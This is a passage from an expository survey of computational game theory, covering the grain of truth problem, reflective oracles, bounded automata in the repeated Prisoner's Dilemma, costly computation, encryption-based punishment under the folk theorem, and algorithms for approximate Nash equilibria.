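They found that the problem becomes tractable if both the number of actions, u, and the number of events per action, e, are small. The running time is then $e^u$ multiplied by a polynomial. With four events per action, the first factor is about a thousand for five actions and about a trillion for twenty. Keeping only one of the two small is not enough, even if the number of agents, the length of the statement and the nesting depth are small too. (For a small number of actions, this depends on a standard assumption similar to P differing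 from NP.)

The problem is NP-hard even for statements with a single level of belief, so limiting how deeply beliefs are nested does not make it tractable. Many cognitive scientists have assumed that the difficulty comes from deep nesting, as in "I think that you think that I think". People do find deeply nested beliefs hard to follow, but van de Pol and colleagues suggest this may be due to other limits, such as working memory.

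### The grain of truth problem

A level l agent can only model agents below its own level, so it may fail to predict an opponent that is more sophisticated or exactly like itself. Infinitely nested beliefs would remove this limit, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that in general an algorithm can only approach the correct beliefs and plans without reaching them.

An alternative is to start with beliefs about the other player's whole strategy and learn from its moves. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this in 1993 for infinitely repeated games. Their Bayesian players start with a probability for each possible strategy of the others, update these probabilities after every round, and always play a best reply to their current beliefs. The initial beliefs contain a grain of truth if every player gives some positive probability to the strategies that the others really use. Kalai and Lehrer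 proved that play then eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies.

The grain of truth, meaning the initial probability a player gives to the other agent's true strategy, can be tiny. If it is one in a million, and the move observed in each round is twice as likely under the true strategy as under the alternatives, then after twenty rounds the player considers the true strategy about as likely as all the others combined.

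It is much harder to make sure that the grain is there at all, because the other player's strategy is a best reply to its own beliefs. A player's list of possible strategies therefore has to include best replies to beliefs about strategies on the same list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small list that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It consists of grim trigger and versions of it that start defecting in a fixed round even if the other player has not. Once anyone has defected, both players expect defection from then on, so defecting is the best reply. Before that, the best reply is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to start defecting soon, which is also a strategy on the list.

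Adding tit for tat to the list breaks this property. A player that may be facing tit for tat can have good reason to cooperate again after a defection, because this might restore cooperation. How long it should keep trying depends on its beliefs, and the resulting strategy is not on the list.

The longer list of all computable strategies also fails, because some of them have no computable best reply. The set of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is too large for a player to give every strategy a positive probability.

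There are also general impossibility results. John Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- Each player has a nearly best reply in the class.
- The class still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping the names of two moves.
- For every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the first gives at least some fixed probability.

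Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in games such as matching pennies. A Bayesian player has a reason to randomise only if two moves have exactly the same expected payoff. Adding small random amounts to the payoffs almost always eliminates such ties. The players then make predictable moves, and they either fail to learn to predict each other or fail to exploit what they have learned.

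### Reflective oracles

Matching pennies is also a problem for players with unlimited computing power. If two deterministic programs could predict each other perfectly, the one that wins when the coins differ would choose the opposite of the other's move, and the other would match it, so no pair of moves could satisfy both. Giving both programs an oracle for the halting problem does not help, because such an oracle cannot in general predict programs that use it.

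Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve this with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A program can query the oracle about whether some program M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and M may use the same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if below. If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer or randomise between them.

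The oracle must be able to randomise because a program can query it about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always output 0, and if it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers with a fair coin flip, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the only case in which the oracle may randomise.

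A player choosing between heads and tails needs to ask the oracle only one question to find a best reply. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let u and v be the expected payoffs of heads and tails. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u − v + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is more than 1/2. If the answer is yes, heads is at least as good as tails, and if it is no, tails is at least as good as heads.

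In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Player A, who wants the coins to match, asks whether B plays heads more than half the time. B, who wants them to differ, asks whether A plays heads less than half the time. If A played heads more than half the time, B would always play tails, so A would always play tails too, which is a contradiction. A similar contradiction arises if A plays heads less than half the time. So both players must choose heads with probability one half, and the oracle supplies the randomness.

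Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. Conversely, they show how to build a game whose equilibria supply valid oracle answers to a finite set of questions about programs, provided the programs query the oracle a bounded number of times and only with questions from that set. The game contains players that copy each other's probabilities, like those in the proof that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

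### Bayesian players with a shared oracle

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a large class of strategies that contains its own best replies. The class consists of every strategy that a randomising program can play with the help of one shared oracle, so it includes all computable strategies. The construction has three parts:

1. Some programs never choose a move. The oracle still answers questions about them, and by varying p, one can narrow down the probability that its answers imply for each move. This turns every program into a complete strategy.
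2. Programs can be numbered, so a program with the oracle can combine all these strategies into a single prediction that gives weight to each of them. A player can use this as its initial belief.
3. The oracle can also compare the expected payoffs of two moves under this belief, even if they are exactly equal. The best reply is therefore in the class too.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that one of these oracles is limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep producing guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. At stage k, the program considers only the first k questions, runs the programs they concern for k steps, and checks whether its rounded answers are consistent. The guesses eventually become accurate, but there is no general way to tell when that has happened.

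Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues completed the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). They proved that Bayesian players with such beliefs eventually play close to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any infinitely repeated game with computable payoffs. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time, although Bayesian players never have to randomise.

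Nachbar's result does not apply to this class because the class violates his condition on deterministic strategies. It contains a randomising strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for program t's move and plays the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class eventually makes a move that this strategy would never make. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either, because it requires payoffs that can change by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also shift the players' beliefs enough to make the expected payoffs of two moves exactly equal.

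Wyeth and colleagues extend their results to players who do not know the rules of the game, or even that there are other players. A Bayesian player in this setting may never learn to play well, because if it believes that an untried move could do permanent damage, it will avoid the move and never test that belief. Thompson sampling solves this problem. The player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the player explore enough that the probability of its strategy being within ε of a best reply approaches 1.

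Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles to model agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates, even though mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents converge to a different kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best given its beliefs about how its behaviour relates to the others'.

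Wyeth and colleagues doubt that the players would all share one oracle, although their convergence results depend on it. In the game of chicken, one reflective oracle may lead to the equilibrium where the first player dares and the second swerves, and another may lead to the reverse. If each player consulted the oracle that favoured it and assumed the other used the same one, both would dare and get −10. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle more plausible when an agent predicts itself and, more speculatively, among members of a common culture or between parts of a single mind.

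## Games in which computation itself is limited or costly

Unlike the Bayesian players with a shared oracle, real players have limited time and memory, and using either usually lowers their payoff. Including these effects in the game changes what the players do. A player that cannot count the rounds may cooperate where a more capable one would defect. A player may also choose a strategy because working out the right reply would take its opponent too much time or memory.

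### Automata that cannot count the rounds

Suppose two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly n times. Both defect in the last round, because nothing they do there can affect later play. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before that either, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. In every Nash equilibrium, both players defect throughout, so in a 100-round game each earns 100 instead of the 300 they would get from cooperating.

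This unravelling starts with a player that recognises the last round. Against grim trigger, a player gains 2 by defecting only in the last round. If it first defects one round earlier, it gains 2 and then loses 2, and if it first defects before that, it loses more than it gains. But an automaton needs n states to defect for the first time in round n against a cooperator. An automaton with fewer states returns to an earlier state by round n and repeats the same cooperative moves forever. Two copies of grim trigger are therefore an equilibrium in a 100-round game if neither player can have more than 99 states, and each earns 300.

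Abraham Neyman proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation is also possible in equilibrium when the automata have far more states than the game has rounds. The equilibria are more complicated in this case, because the automata have enough states to count all n rounds. As Halpern and Pass (2014) explain in *Algorithmic Rationality*, the players first make random moves for a short time and must then remember them. Remembering m random choices between two moves takes about $2^m$ states, so a phase of roughly log n rounds can fill a memory whose size is polynomial in n, leaving no states for counting. Filling $2^n$ states would take about n random rounds, which is the whole game.

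Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis sharpened Neyman's bounds in 1994. The last three rows of the table follow Halpern's summary of both results. The middle two rows hold for sufficiently long games.

| Number of states in an n-round game | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Between 2 and n − 1 for both players | Two copies of grim trigger cooperate in every round |
| Between $n^{1/k}$ and $n^k$ for both players | Some equilibrium pays each player more than 3 − 1/k per round |
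| Fewer than $2^{cn}$ for at least one player, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)) | Some equilibrium pays each player more than 3 − ε per round |
| At least $2^{n-1}$ for both players | Both players defect in every round |

For an average payoff above 2.9, ε is 0.1 and c is about 0.0076. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the limit in the third row would be about $6 \times 10^{22}$ states, and only one of the players needs to be subject to it. Cooperation disappears at exponential size because an automaton with $2^n - 1$ states can have a separate state for every possible sequence of the opponent's moves. The limit then rules out no strategy, so the unravelling argument applies again.

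A much larger automaton can also exploit a smaller one. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* discusses Elchanan Ben-Porath's results on infinitely repeated zero-sum games. In matching pennies, a player with m states can defend itself by repeating a randomly chosen sequence of m moves. If the opponent's size grows more slowly than exponentially in m, its extra states are worth almost nothing in the long run. An opponent with somewhat more than $2^m$ states, which is well over a billion when m is 30, can eventually win almost every round. It guesses the cycle of moves the smaller automaton will repeat, plays the best replies to that cycle, and tries another guess if it was wrong.

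### Paying for each state

Neyman's players face no penalty for using every state up to their limit. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who want the highest possible average payoff and, among the automata that achieve it, prefer the one with the fewest states. Rubinstein proved that if each player's choice of automaton must remain optimal at every stage of the game, cooperation cannot be the outcome.

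For example, two copies of grim trigger cooperate forever, so neither uses the state in which it defects. Either player could drop that state and get the same payoff by cooperating unconditionally, but its opponent would then do better by defecting. Players never have to carry out a threat that works, so even the slightest preference for smaller automata leads them to drop it.

### Paying for a machine's running

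Halpern and Pass generalise this idea from automata to arbitrary programs, which they call machines. Each player chooses a machine that takes the player's private information as input and outputs a move. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine and input, which can represent running time, memory, program length, use of randomness, or the effort of switching from another strategy. Payoffs depend on both the moves and these numbers.

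One of their examples has a single player, who must say whether a random odd number between $2^{100}$ and $2^{101}$ is prime. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong answer loses 1,000, and declining to answer earns 1. Running a machine for two or more units of time costs 2. A machine that always gives the same output takes one unit and costs nothing, but testing whether a number is prime takes longer than two. About one in 35 odd numbers of this size is prime, which gives these averages:

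| Machine | Average payoff before costs | Cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the number and answers correctly | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always answers "composite" | About −27 | 0 | About −27 |
| Always answers "prime" | About −971 | 0 | About −971 |
| Always declines | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Declining is best, even though primality can be tested in polynomial time. The player would run the test only if it cost less than 1, so the decision depends on the actual cost for a number of this size, not on the problem's complexity class.

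The example also differs from ordinary games, in which a strategy that is best on average is best for every input that can occur. If the number is prime, the best machine for it always answers "prime", since that earns 2 at no cost. The player cannot combine the best machines for all the numbers into one without incurring the cost of the computation that tells the numbers apart.

A game can also have no equilibrium when computation reduces players' payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that 2 is deducted from a player's payoff if their machine randomises and 1 if it does not. A player who randomises could switch to the best single move against the opponent's strategy, which earns at least as much before the deduction and lowers the deduction by 1. Neither player can therefore randomise in equilibrium. But if both moves are fixed, at least one player would gain by switching to another move.

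The same happens if only the first 10,000 steps of computation are free. A machine that flips fair coins cannot choose a move with probability exactly 1/3 in a fixed number of steps, because after $T$ flips every probability is a whole number divided by $2^T$. But it can come close enough to 1/3 that neither player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies.

Halpern and Pass show that the equilibrium is restored if randomising does not itself reduce a player's payoff. They consider players who choose from a finite set of deterministic machines, with finitely many possible inputs and payoffs that a program can compute. Since only the chosen machine's computation counts against the player, the machines are like moves in an ordinary finite game. Nash's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium, and they show that programs can produce the probabilities used in that equilibrium.

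In their framework, a penalty for using memory can even support cooperation. They consider a finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player sees the opponent's last move before choosing its own, so tit for tat needs no memory. Both players lose 3 if they both defect, and a lone cooperator loses 5. The best reply to tit for tat is to defect only in the last round, which requires counting. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, defecting in the last of n rounds gains only $2δ^n$. With δ = 0.9 and 50 rounds, this is about 0.01, so a slightly larger penalty for memory makes tit for tat a best reply to itself. Rubinstein's players give up cooperation because the ability to punish requires an extra state, whereas tit for tat can punish here without using memory.

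Halpern and Pass suggest testing this explanation on people, who often cooperate in such games, by displaying the number of rounds left. If the display changed their behaviour, that would suggest that keeping count takes mental effort. The framework assumes that players know what every machine does and how much its complexity reduces their payoff, but it leaves out the effort of finding the best machine, which can be very large.

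### Using hard problems against an opponent

A player can gain by posing a problem that its opponent lacks the computation to solve. In *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai describe a game in which player 1 sends player 2 an n-bit number. Player 2 wins 1 from player 1 if it finds the number's prime factors and loses 1 to player 1 otherwise. With unlimited computation, player 2 always wins. If factoring is hard enough, player 1 wins in practice by sending a large random number.

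Costs can also turn an advantage into a disadvantage. In another of their examples, two players each buy a chess program for a match with a $100,000 prize. Program A costs $10,000 and program B costs $50,000. The table ignores draws.

| White buys | Black buys | White's chance of winning | White's average profit | Black's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 55% | $45,000 | $35,000 |
| A | B | 13% | $3,000 | $37,000 |
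| B | A | 93% | $43,000 | −$3,000 |
| B | B | 51% | $1,000 | −$1,000 |

Both players pay the same prices, and White is more likely to win when they use the same program. Upgrading to B raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points, worth $38,000, and Black's by 42 points, worth $42,000. The upgrade costs $40,000, so only Black buys it, and Black wins 87% of the time.

Fixed costs like these do not make such games harder to solve. If each player paid its costs to the opponent instead of to a software company, all best replies, and therefore all equilibria, would stay the same, because neither player controls what it receives from the other. The game would again be zero-sum, so linear programming could find an equilibrium.

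Computational hardness can also protect a player. A tennis player who serves left or right wants to be unpredictable, but choosing at random takes effort. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a long one that an observer with limited computing time cannot predict much better than by guessing. Halpern and Pass describe an equilibrium in which the server uses such a generator and the receiver does not try to predict it, because the small advantage would not justify the computation.

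### The folk theorem and its limits

Several players can also use pseudorandom moves to coordinate against another player. This matters in a dispute over whether equilibria are easier to find when a game repeats forever.

The folk theorem suggests that equilibria are easier to find when a game is repeated. Players can sustain any average payoffs that they can reach together and that give each player at least its threat point, the lowest payoff the others can force on it. They follow an agreed schedule of moves, and if one player deviates, the others hold it to its threat point forever. For two players, this leads to a polynomial-time algorithm, which Michael Littman and Peter Stone published in 2005. With only one opponent to punish, finding the best punishment amounts to solving a zero-sum game, which linear programming can do.

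*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) showed that this approach fails with three or more players. Even computing the threat point is NP-hard, because the punishers randomise independently. In the proof, two punishers each name a node in a network and one of three colours. The third player, the victim, picks a punisher and guesses which node that punisher named. The victim gets 1 if the guess is right, if the punishers give one node two colours, or if they give two linked nodes the same colour. Otherwise it gets 0.

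If a network with $n$ nodes has a colouring in which linked nodes always differ, the punishers can agree on this colouring, name nodes at random and hold the victim's payoff to $1/n$. Otherwise, the victim can get at least $1/n + 1/(3n^2)$. Deciding whether a network has such a colouring is NP-complete.

The players might still find an equilibrium without computing the threat point. To rule out a fast general method for doing so, Borgs and colleagues add a third player, the kibitzer, to an arbitrary two-player game. The kibitzer picks one of the two players and recommends a move. If that move would have earned the player more in the original game than the move the player made, the player transfers the difference to the kibitzer. If it would have earned less, the kibitzer transfers the difference to the player. These transfers are the only payoffs.

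In a game of matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. If the player who wants the coins to match chooses heads 60% of the time and the second player flips a fair coin, the kibitzer can recommend tails to the second player. Tails would win 60% of the time instead of 50%, so the kibitzer earns 0.1 per round on average.

Each of the three players can guarantee itself at least 0, and their payoffs add up to 0, so in equilibrium each earns exactly 0. If the two original players did not play an equilibrium of their own game in some round, the kibitzer could profit in that round and then avoid losses by recommending moves that one of them was already making. So the original players must play an equilibrium of their own game in every round. Finding even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more players is therefore PPAD-complete under randomized reductions.

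### Coordinated punishment through encryption

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept this proof but dispute what it implies for bounded players. Borgs and colleagues require that no deviation be profitable, even one that no polynomial-time program could carry out, and their players cannot remember secret random numbers from one round to the next. Halpern and colleagues restrict all players, including those that deviate, to polynomial time and let them remember such numbers. If secure public-key encryption exists and the players care enough about later rounds, a polynomial-time algorithm can then find an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of players.

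In public-key encryption, a player publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to it, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts them. The equilibrium strategy works as follows:

1. The players repeat a fixed schedule of moves, which the algorithm derives from a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game.
2. If a player deviates, each of the others creates a pair of keys and announces its public key through its moves. Some moves stand for 0 and others for 1, because the players have no other way to communicate.
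3. One of the punishers picks a random seed, encrypts it with the other punishers' public keys and sends them the results, again through its moves.
4. The punishers use the seed to generate the same pseudorandom numbers, which determine their joint moves from then on.

The deviator sees every message but cannot read the seed, so it cannot usefully predict the punishers' moves. It may profit while they exchange keys, but this phase is too short to matter much to a patient player.

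Coordination also makes the best punishment easy to compute. In the colouring game, the punishers can use their shared numbers to name the same random node and colour as each other every time, so they never contradict each other. The victim then gets only 1/n, whether or not the network has a suitable colouring. In general, linear programming finds the best coordinated punishment.

Punishing a deviator forever may also hurt the punishers, who might then prefer not to do it. Halpern and colleagues therefore give another version, in which the players return to the schedule after a limited time. For every public key, some program already contains the matching secret key, even if nobody can find that program efficiently, so the players in this version use each key only briefly to limit what a player could gain from such a program.

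These strategies, like the equilibria between time-limited programs that quiz each other, depend on a problem that the players cannot solve. A player that broke the encryption could read the seed, predict every punishing move and reply to it. The equilibrium lasts only while the problem behind the encryption stays hard for every player. The December 2026 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but it does not name any algorithms.

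### Feigning weakness

A player may also gain by using less computing power than it has. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) studies this in a model where each player commits in advance to an endless sequence of moves that eventually repeats. A player's computing power is the length of the repeating part, and its payoff is averaged over the long run.

At first, the players must use their full power. In matching pennies, suppose the player who wants the coins to match has power 2 and repeats "heads, tails", while the other has power 3 and repeats "heads, tails, tails". Over six rounds, each move in one sequence meets each move in the other exactly once, so both players win half the time. The first player could raise its share of wins to 2/3 by always playing tails, but the second could not do better by changing its sequence. With enough power, the players can make the largest possible gain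 from such a change as small as they like.

If both players have the same power, their sequences line up round by round. A player that wins at most half the time could win every round by choosing the right sequence of the same length, so it can always gain at least 1/2. Li and Deng prove a general version of this result for players whose powers grow without limit while the relative difference between them approaches zero. Such players can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if their powers are never equal from some point on.

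Feigning weakness helps a player when it lets them line up their sequence with the opponent's. In the example, the player with power 3 wins only half the time against "heads, tails", whatever sequence of length 3 they repeat. If they can use a shorter sequence, they can repeat "tails, heads" and win every round.

Once both players have this freedom, matching pennies has no equilibrium of this kind, not even an approximate one. Suppose neither player could gain more than ε by switching. The player with the longer sequence could match the other's length and win every round, so it must already win at least 1 − ε of the time. The other player then wins at most ε of the time, but could win at least 1 − ε by swapping every heads and tails. That gain of at least 1 − 2ε cannot exceed ε, so ε must be at least 1/3.

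Li and Deng attribute this to uncertainty about how much power the opponent is using. In the proof, however, each player replies to a sequence it knows exactly. The result depends on players not being allowed to choose sequences at random. If both players picked their sequences by flipping fair coins, each would win half the time on average against any fixed sequence, and neither could gain by switching.

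The paper's title refers to a classic theorem that rational agents with the same prior beliefs will not trade just because they have different private information, since an offer to trade reveals that the other side expects to profit. Li and Deng liken reaching an equilibrium to not trading, and failing to reach one to trading. This is only an analogy, because their model has no goods, prices or private information.

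## Cases that are easier: special games, approximation and learning

The hardness results for equilibria concern worst-case games, and most of them concern exact answers. Players can often avoid the difficulty if the game has a simple structure, if they accept a small error, or if they learn from repeated play, though each of these has drawbacks.

### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as a penalty kick, one player's gain is the other's loss. The table gives the kicker's chance of scoring, which the kicker wants to raise and the goalkeeper wants to lower.

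| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 50% | 90% |
| Kick right | 80% | 60% |

Suppose the kicker had to announce the probability x of kicking left. The chance of scoring would then be 0.8 − 0.3x if the keeper dived left and 0.6 + 0.3x if the keeper dived right, and the keeper would choose the side with the lower chance. The kicker therefore wants the largest number v that satisfies v ≤ 0.8 − 0.3x and v ≤ 0.6 + 0.3x. This is a linear program, and its solution is x = 1/3 and v = 0.7. In the solution to the keeper's linear program, the keeper dives left half the time, which holds the kicker to the same 70%.

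The two values are always equal, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, so the two solutions form a Nash equilibrium. Roughgarden derives the theorem from the fact that the two linear programs are duals of each other. Polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming therefore find an equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game. All equilibria of such a game give the same payoffs, and any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other, so the players don't have to agree on an equilibrium or predict each other.

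This breaks down for general payoffs. In an example of Roughgarden's, Alice and Bob each choose a restaurant and want to eat together, but Alice prefers Italian food and Bob prefers Thai:

| | Bob chooses Italian | Bob chooses Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses Italian | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice chooses Thai | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Alice can guarantee herself an average of 2/3 by choosing Italian with probability 1/3, and Bob can guarantee himself 2/3 by choosing Thai with probability 1/3. But these cautious strategies are not best replies to each other. Bob would go to the Italian restaurant two thirds of the time, so Alice could earn 4/3 by always going there.

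The set of equilibria also can't be the solution set of a linear program, because the average of two solutions of a linear program is always another solution. In this game, both players choosing Italian is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Thai. If each player averages the two by flipping a coin, the result is not an equilibrium, because Alice earns 0.75 and could earn 1 by always choosing Italian.

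Few other classes of two-player games are known to be easy. Adding the two players' payoffs in each cell is one way to measure how far a game is from zero-sum. In a rank-1 game, each sum is a number for the row multiplied by a number for the column. Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025) report in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for finding an equilibrium in these games. The problem is PPAD-hard for games of rank 3 or higher.

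The problem is also PPAD-hard if every payoff is 0 or 1, or if each row and column contains only a constant number of nonzero payoffs. It can be easier when both restrictions apply. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) cites an efficient algorithm for 2-sparse games with payoffs of 0 and 1, and a proof that the problem is PPAD-hard for games with these payoffs when the sparsity is log n.

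Three-player zero-sum games are, as a class, no easier to solve than general two-player games, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if one adds a player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' combined payoff.

### Searching for an approximate equilibrium

Suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by switching. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game with n moves per player has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses only on the order of (log n)/ε² different moves.

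The argument starts from an exact equilibrium, which exists by Nash's theorem. For each player, we draw k moves at random from their equilibrium strategy, allowing repeats, and the player then chooses uniformly from that list.

1. A move's expected payoff against the opponent's list is an average over k independent draws from the opponent's original strategy. By a standard inequality, it differs from the move's payoff against that strategy by more than ε/2 with probability at most $2e^{-kε^2/2}$.
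2. The two players have 2n moves altogether. If k is above 2 ln(4n)/ε², the probabilities of a larger error add up to less than 1, so some pair of lists has no such error for any move.
3. Every move on a player's list was a best reply in the original equilibrium. With these lists, it earns at most ε/2 less than before, and any alternative earns at most ε/2 more than the original best reply did. Switching therefore gains at most ε.

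An algorithm can try all $n^{2k}$ pairs of lists and check each one without knowing the exact equilibrium. For a million moves per player and an error of 1/4, k is 487, so there are $10^{5844}$ pairs. The table compares this with a polynomial and with trying every pair of subsets of the moves.

| Method | Steps for $10^6$ moves | Steps for $10^{12}$ moves |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps | $10^{18}$ | $10^{36}$ |
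| Trying every pair of lists, for ε = 1/4 | $10^{5844}$ | $10^{22{,}296}$ |
| Trying every pair of subsets | $10^{602{,}060}$ | about $10^{600{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ |

Squaring the number of moves doubles the exponent of 10 in the first row, almost quadruples it in the second and multiplies it by a million in the third. The second kind of growth, called quasi-polynomial, is far slower than exponential growth, but the search still takes far too long to be practical.

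A more careful count reduces the number of strategy pairs to search. *Sharp Bounds for Selector Advice and Oblivious Equilibrium Search* (2026) bounds the size of a list of strategy pairs that is fixed without seeing the game and contains an ε-equilibrium of every game with n moves per player. For the same million moves per player and error of 1/4, the leading term of the bound gives about $10^{663}$ pairs.

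### Why the search may be necessary

In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, Aviad Rubinstein (2016) proved that quasi-polynomial time is nearly optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD holds. (He is not the Rubinstein who studied automata.) For some constant ε, finding an ε-equilibrium then takes $n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}}$ steps, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. Under this hypothesis, finding another end of a line in the model problem for PPAD takes about $2^m$ steps, where m is the length of the circuits that describe the network, though the exponent may be smaller by a factor of a power of log m.

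*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) describes an earlier reduction that shows where the logarithm in the exponent comes from. The reduction starts from a game with $m$ players on each of two sides. Each player has two moves and interacts with at most three players on the other side. The assumption is that finding even an approximate equilibrium of this game takes about $2^m$ steps.

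In the new two-player game, each player represents one side. On each move, a player chooses a block of about √m original players and a move for each of them. Two random blocks of this size contain a constant number of interacting pairs on average, enough for the payoffs to depend on those interactions. This resembles the birthday paradox, in which a fairly small group probably contains two people with the same birthday.

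If m is 10,000, there are 100 blocks of 100 players, and each player in the new game has N = $100 × 2^{100}$ moves, or about $10^{32}$. The original $2^{10{,}000}$ steps are about $N^{94}$, and the exponent 94 is close to log N, which is about 107 in base 2.

Golowich also shows that the 1/ε² in the exponent is close to optimal when ε shrinks slowly as the game grows. The earlier reduction gave only 1/ε. Golowich's reduction makes one player's blocks larger than the other's and uses a small selection of move combinations for the larger blocks. He generated these results with GPT-5.6. They also depend on the PCP for PPAD conjecture, which states that it is PPAD-hard to find strategies in such many-player games that leave most players close to a best reply. OpenAI proved this conjecture in September 2026.

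The Exponential Time Hypothesis for 3-SAT was refuted in October 2026, but that result does not refute the version for PPAD. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the new 3-SAT algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than a power of its logarithm, which the version for PPAD already allows.

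### Errors that polynomial time can achieve

Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger errors. A short one by Constantinos Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Christos Papadimitriou guarantees an error of at most 1/2. It picks any row, finds the column player's best reply to it, and then finds the row player's best reply to that column. The column player always plays that column, and the row player flips a fair coin to choose between the two rows. Each player plays a best reply to the other's actual move at least half the time and can gain at most 1 the rest of the time, so neither gains more than 1/2 on average by switching.

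Later algorithms reduced the error to 0.3393 by 2008 and to just above 1/3 by 2023. They adjust the players' strategies to reduce the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching, stopping when no small change reduces it further. They then combine the strategies found at that point.

*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) achieved an error of about 0.3095 in October 2026. Better analysis of the earlier algorithms could not have achieved this, because on some games those algorithms do no better than their guarantees. Li and Li used OpenAI's Codex to propose and refine candidate algorithms and to develop the proof. They began the project after Davit Gondauri wrote to them about a preprint reporting an error only $7.5 × 10^{-45}$ below 1/3.

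*Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) gives an algorithm with an error of about 0.293 for symmetric games, in which the two players have the same moves and payoffs. The algorithm solves a series of zero-sum games, and solving the first is enough for an error of 1/3. In that first game, one player names two moves, i and j, and the other names one move, k. The first player earns what i would earn against k in the original game, minus what k would earn against j.

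- If v is at most 1/3, the second player has a mixed strategy x such that no move earns over 1/3 more against x than x earns against any move. In particular, no move earns over 1/3 more against x than x earns against itself. Both players can therefore use x.
- If v is above 1/3, let a and b be the first player's optimal mixtures of i and j. Against every move k, the strategy a earns at least v more than k earns against b. Taking k from b shows that a earns at least v against b, and taking k from a then shows that a earns at least 2v against itself. Since 2v is above 2/3 and no payoff is above 1, neither player can gain more than 1/3 by switching from a.

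The algorithm reduces the error below 1/3 by repeatedly mixing a with solutions of further zero-sum games. Thirteen such steps are enough to reach 0.3.

For two players, nobody knows the smallest error that a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve. Aviad Rubinstein's theorem rules out some small constant error, under its assumption, and Li and Li's algorithm achieves 0.3095. For any fixed number p of players, a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an error of 1 − 1/p, which is at most 0.99 with up to 100 players. Deng and colleagues proved, under the same assumption as for two players, that for every fixed error below 1, there is a number of players at which finding an equilibrium with that error takes quasi-polynomial time.

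The proof turns a two-player game into a many-player game in which every payoff is 0 or 1 and the average payoff is close to 0 whatever the players do. If the players' strategies don't reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, each player could earn almost 1 by switching to another move. Any strategies with an error below the chosen limit must therefore reveal such an equilibrium. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol helped find the proof.

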